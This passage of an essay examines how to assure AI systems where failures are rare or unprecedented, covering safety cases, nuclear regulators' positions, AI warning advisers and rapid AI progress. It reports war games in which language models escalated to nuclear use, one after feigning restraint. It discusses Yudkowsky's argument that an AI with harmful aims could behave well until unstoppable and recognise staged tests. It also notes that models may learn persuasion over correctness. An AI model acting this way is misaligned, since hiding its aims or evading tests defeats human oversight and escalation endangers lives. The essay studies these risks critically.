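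Bloomfield and Rushby address the problem by treating the case as a tool for challenge. The more harm a system could do, the more independent the people who check it should be. Their own method, Assurance 2.0, requires explicit counter-arguments, which the case's writers must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. For the valley, one counter-argument would be that the 30 floods in shadow mode came from only eight storms. If the supplier could not refute it, the assessor should count eight trials instead of 30, which would raise the upper confidence bound on the model's miss rate from 9.5% to 31%.

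Counter-arguments help only if someone has a reason to find good ones. A supplier can fill a table with weak objections and answer them all. The council should appoint the reviewer itself, pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and give the reviewer access to failed tests and discarded versions of the software. The reviewer should examine the first sub-claim most closely, since it depends most on judgement.

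A safety case that meets those conditions is better than a set of test reports because reviewers can see where to challenge it. If it doesn't meet them, the critics are right that it may mainly persuade the people who wrote it.

### What regulators accept

The 2024 paper from CNSC, ONR and NRC states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. That claim seems too strong if it covers every kind of test, since 299 randomly chosen floods without a miss would give a valid bound on the miss rate in the valley. The claim is much more persuasive for nuclear safety equipment, where the permitted failure rates are far lower and nobody can sample the conditions of a real accident. The regulators also doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance for most AI systems, because they have too many internal states to test.

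They conclude that the necessary reliability may have to come from the design of the whole system. In many cases, this would mean adding the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop its unknown failures from causing harm. They add that a simple system may not need AI. The paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor official guidance. Approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

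British work since then has moved slightly towards acceptance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) report *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises new research that ONR commissioned. The researchers still found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that a wide range of nuclear systems could use AI successfully in combination with other technology. ONR itself now sees signs that a suitable design could make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

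The report describes a project in which regulators and companies discussed two uses of AI on images, including the search for defects in manufactured parts. Real defects are rare because manufacturing standards are high, so developers have few examples for training. The participants found no fundamental conflict with existing British rules. But in some cases the AI played only a small part, and later steps partly compensated for its mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence that ONR would approve a system that depended on AI.

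ONR also suggests strict controls when operators first use such a system, some of which could be dropped later if experience shows they are unnecessary. None of this is a formal regulatory position. A separate team will decide on any real application, so the staff who helped develop an idea will not judge it. ONR (2026) said it would review progress on the two uses after a year.

According to Operations Engineer, an earlier British pilot produced a graded approach to using machine learning for equipment whose structural strength matters to safety. Machine learning could support automated processes where a failure would matter little, and could be used cautiously to help set safety margins where a failure would matter more. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument in a safety case for the most important components.

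An international group reached a similar view after writing a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant's data for anomalies. Regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the project. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* reports that where safety depended on the AI's output, participants considered explanations of that output necessary but not sufficient, and also wanted several layers of protection. These could include checking the AI against fixed rules or a physics model, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The group recommended work on standards for verifying AI, which the industry still lacks.

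The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. According to Burton, the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with targets that testers can check. The developer still has to argue that meeting those targets in tests implies meeting the criterion on the road.

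Developers of general-purpose AI have mostly tried to improve the model itself instead of adding independent backups. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of independent guards or layered protection in the company and national safety frameworks they examined, apart from one research proposal. The frameworks relied on people trying to provoke bad behaviour and on adjusting the model afterwards, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. These developers don't know how their models will be used, so they can't design the surrounding equipment. A customer who builds a flood alarm on such a model would have to supply the gauge, the monitor and the safety case.

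## Judging systems for events that have never happened

The nuclear adviser is the AI system that tells a head of government whether a report of incoming missiles is real. There has never been such an attack, so an assessor has none to replay and can't wait for the next one, as the valley's supplier can with floods. Nobody can stage a true attack either. The adviser may still be excellent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) points out that a system can be accurate and yet untrusted because existing tools can't establish its accuracy.

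### Evidence without the event

Some parts of the adviser's task can be tested on real events. Countries launch space rockets and test missiles every year, so engineers can count how often the system detects a launch and how often it mistakes sunlight for one. But they can't count how often it correctly judges that a launch is an attack.

A system can also do well on the parts of a task and still combine them badly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives an example from a simulated nuclear crisis. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It then forecast another threat, but the opponent struck that turn.

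An assessor can give the AI adviser and a panel of experts the same invented crises and compare their answers. Agreement is weak evidence for trusting the adviser, because the experts have never seen a nuclear attack either, and a model trained on their writings may repeat their mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because reviewers can look for the reason, for example when the adviser puts the chance that an alarm is real at 90% and the experts put it at 10%.

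Inconsistent answers can prove an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the adviser puts the chance that an alarm is real at 30%, and in a fresh session, given the same reports, puts the chance that it is false at 90%. The two figures should add up to 100%, so their combined error is at least 20 percentage points. Testers can also change the order of the reports or convert kilometres to miles, and check that the answer stays the same. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests checking whether a system contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. Passing these checks doesn't show that a system is accurate, because a program that answered 50% to every question would pass them all.

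The adviser could also build a record on events that do happen, such as troop movements and border clashes. The hardest of these questions is whether an assessor can learn anything from that record about how the adviser would perform in a nuclear attack. The same question also arises for AI that gives political advice.

### What people propose to use AI for

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets, judging how a conflict might escalate and communicating during a crisis.

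In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) consider an earlier stage, when intelligence analysts try to foresee a war or a coup. They find AI promising for tracking signs that a conflict is becoming more likely and for listing possible outcomes right after a shock. But they conclude that no current system can reliably predict such events, because conflicts are rare, their triggers can be random, and researchers have collected the data unsystematically.

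One proposal is to standardise the existing data, add synthetic data, and eventually build a simulation that would run thousands of times to show how wars might start. It could suggest possibilities that analysts had missed. But every simulated war would follow from the designers' assumptions about why wars start, so the results would not be observations of real wars.

The shortage is worse for nuclear crises. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She also says that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A warning system might run for years in peacetime without a false alarm, then encounter unusual flights, dispersed submarines and jammed radar for the first time during a crisis, when its accuracy matters most.

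### What language models did in war games

Because real cases are scarce, researchers have turned to war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models, now long out of date, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

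GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario. Because a run contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per run in the scenario that began without any conflict. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions.

Even the records with no nuclear attacks cover few runs. Thirty runs without an attack give an upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the chance of one in a similar run. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and found that escalation was often sudden and unpredictable.

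Payne's experiment used newer models and put them under more pressure. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 led rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options, while Payne scored the options on a scale that reached 1,000.

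In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets. Each model played 12 games against its rivals and one against itself. The game against itself counts twice because the model took both sides, so the percentages below are out of 14.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
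|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 to 900.

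Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, but it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 ever did. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars to this rule, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's choice.

### Why the games are weak evidence about advice

Payne's rules reward escalation. The player who takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player can win by launching an all-out attack if the other side does not do the same that turn. The rules count territory and damage to armed forces, but not civilian deaths.

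This matters most for Payne's finding that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. He suggests that training may have made conceding harder for the models than escalating, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was usually a bad move in this game.

The models were also playing characters. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. A model that plays such a leader boldly may still give cautious advice when an official asks whether a radar reading is real. It may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Payne had each model play both countries and found that its style stayed much the same. The assigned character is therefore less likely to explain the differences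 between models, but this doesn't show how any of them would behave outside a game.

It is also uncertain whether deadlines caused GPT-5.2's change. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, including one about the survival of the regime and one about fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of deadline and scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

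Models escalated in both experiments, and the experiments have different weaknesses, so it is harder to blame the escalation entirely on one set of rules. Rivera and colleagues add that people tend to be more cautious than the models in similar games. They suggest, but haven't tested, that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that the models learned from those writings.

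A war game can therefore refute a claim more easily than it can support one. If a supplier says that its model will always advise restraint, a few games in which the model attacks are enough to show that its restraint depends on the circumstances. But 1,000 peaceful games would show only that the model stays peaceful in games like those.

### Should AI help to give warning?

The best argument for giving AI a limited role is that it could give leaders more time to check a report and calm a crisis, because Messmer expects it to find patterns in sensor data faster than people can. People also make mistakes under stress, and nobody knows how reliable they are. Payne notes that in 80 years with nuclear weapons, there has been no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers. Even if every year were an independent trial under the same conditions, that record would be compatible with an annual chance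 of nearly 4%, so it doesn't give AI systems a proven human standard to meet.

The main argument against trusting an AI system to detect attacks is that it would give too many false alarms. Suppose a real attack happens, on average, on one day in 10 million, and the system is certain to detect it but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. (Both figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely a real attack is.) The system would give about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

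Checking the AI's alarms against a separate radar system could rule out most of the false ones. If the radar also detected every attack and gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, independently of the AI, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would then be real ten times out of eleven. But suppose one in 100 of the AI's false alarms has a cause that also fools the radar, such as a corrupted shared data feed. Joint false alarms would become about 100 times as common, and ten out of eleven joint alarms would be false.

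A leader who acted on a joint alarm would be assuming that the two systems fail independently, which nobody can test under attack. The AI's alarm is a poor reason to fire, though it does justify examining the evidence more closely.

On that basis, a limited role is defensible. The AI could prompt people to examine particular readings while the existing sensors and procedures stayed in place. If the AI missed an attack, the existing system would still have its usual chance of detecting it. This benefit disappears if governments remove existing checks because the AI seems to work, or use the time it saves to shorten their procedures.

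### Advice during rapid AI progress

Governments may also want AI advice on unprecedented political decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down, a century of technological progress will probably fit into a decade soon after AI matches human researchers. Leaders might then have to decide within months how to govern the settlement of space, or what AI systems are owed if some of them are conscious, with no earlier cases to check the advice against.

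MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an adviser could earn trust by making forecasts that people later compare with events, or by solving mathematical problems whose solutions people can verify. They suggest that this trust could then extend to more controversial questions that are harder to check.

Critics reply that a period of rapid change would not allow enough time to build a record. If ten years of ordinary change happened in one, a twelve-month record would show how well the adviser had understood a world that was already the equivalent of ten years out of date. Asking more questions would help only partly, because one unexpected event could make a thousand forecasts about the same year all wrong.

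They also doubt that a good record on checkable questions would transfer to other kinds. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and programming because a computer can check each answer immediately. Answers in philosophy and long-term strategy can't be checked this way. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that an adviser reasons well about everything or only about the kinds of question that gave quick feedback in training. Either adviser would do well on 1,000 checkable questions, so after seeing 1,000 good answers, the assessor should still think the two equally likely.

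Testers need questions that differ from the training data but have answers that can be checked. Forethought (2024) proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months as a test bed for longer ones. Researchers would test which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts over those months, including whether analogies help, and rely on the same kinds for questions about later years. They could also train a model only on material from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and ask it what happened next. This is difficult because old web pages may include later corrections, and synthetic training data written by a current model may include information from after the cutoff.

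Success in these tests would be evidence of transfer, since an adviser that was good only on familiar questions should do worse. But unlike a 30-year forecast, which can eventually be checked, the question of whether an AI system deserves rights may never have an answer that everyone accepts.

Forethought recognises this limit in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. It expects that forecasting tools can earn an impressive record, but it is much more worried about AI that does conceptual research. If developers reward a model for explanations that people find helpful, it may learn to be persuasive instead of correct, and its users may not notice. People might also come to depend on a mediocre adviser so early that a better one could never replace it. Forethought therefore wants systems that outsiders can audit.

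People accept many claims they have never checked, such as the distance to the Sun, because other people have checked them and could have exposed a mistake. Defenders of AI advice can point to this, but it is a weaker reason to trust a new moral or strategic argument that only an AI system can follow. A good record justifies giving the adviser's arguments a careful hearing, but not acting on a conclusion that nobody can examine, especially if the action can't be undone.

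### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar doubt to the safety of AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong.

Engineers normally learn by testing a weak system and repairing it when it fails. But a weak AI system has no opportunity to take control from people, so its behaviour can't show what it would do if it had the opportunity. A system that had harmful aims and understood its position would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and if it failed then, nobody would be left to repair it.

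A demand, as the term was used for the flood alarm, is here an occasion when the system could cause irreversible harm and must not. There have been no such demands, so without other assumptions the upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 100%. A billion harmless conversations don't lower that bound, because none of them was a demand.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). In a low-stakes setting, such as spam filtering, a few bad decisions do little harm, so developers need good performance only on average and can retrain the system when its performance drops. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can be catastrophic, and retraining afterwards is too late. The same model can move from one setting to the other without any change to its software if somebody gives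 it control of more important equipment, so people have some choice about how high the stakes become.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be a first critical try but disagrees that developers can learn little from earlier failures. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems should show milder versions of the same faults that researchers can study. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Christiano's definition of a slow transition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output would then grow by about 19% a year for four years, which would be hard to miss.

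OpenAI's long-task model supports part of this reply, since its failures in internal use in 2026 led the company to suspend and repair it. But OpenAI could withdraw the model, so the episode is not evidence of how a model would behave if nobody could withdraw it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because he argues that systems could behave well until the critical point.

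A system can fail suddenly even when the events it faces grow gradually. Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights worked during smaller power cuts, then failed in the San Francisco blackout. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reversed course more deliberately. It acted with relative restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that pattern when it forecast a conventional attack. On turn 19, just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign. A game can't show that a real system would do this, but it shows how a forecast based on past restraint can fail when the incentives change.

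The disagreement depends largely on what would cause the disaster. If the cause were carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, weaker systems would make similar mistakes with less harm, and Christiano's reply is convincing. If the cause were an aim that the system could act on only once it was powerful, smaller failures might never reveal it. Testers can stage false opportunities to do harm, but a capable system may recognize them as tests. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a good safety record can't by itself justify the first critical try, though it doesn't prove that the try will fail.

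### Choices when the evidence falls short

An assessor who can't support a claim can look for a narrower one that can be tested. No test can show that an AI system will recognise a nuclear attack, but engineers can test whether it recognises sunlight on clouds, and a government could use it only for that. Balakrishnan and colleagues would similarly restrict models used for strategic warning, treating their output as one item for an analyst to compare with others, never as a finished assessment. Such limits have to be enforceable, because hurried officials may ask a system that reads images well to judge what the enemy intends.

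A government can also keep the decision with people. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer wants every nuclear-armed state to make the same commitment. The agreement would give people little real control if a leader had three minutes to decide and saw only the AI's conclusion. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with little thought, which in effect leaves the decision to the machine. To decide for themselves, people need the original readings, time to question them, and practice handling wrong advice.

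People who must act before they know enough can choose an action they can undo. A leader who receives an alarm can order another check or telephone the other government. Putting bombers on alert is also reversible in principle, but the other side may take it for preparation to attack. In Payne's games, only the player who suffered an accidental escalation knew it was an accident. For decisions about the distant future, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would leave time to work out better rules.

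The remaining choice is not to deploy the system. This is right when a mistake would be irreversible and none of the other measures would prevent it, as with a system that could launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Refusing may leave slow or unreliable arrangements in place, and a government may fear that a rival will automate first. That fear is a reason to negotiate limits with the rival, but it isn't evidence that the system works.
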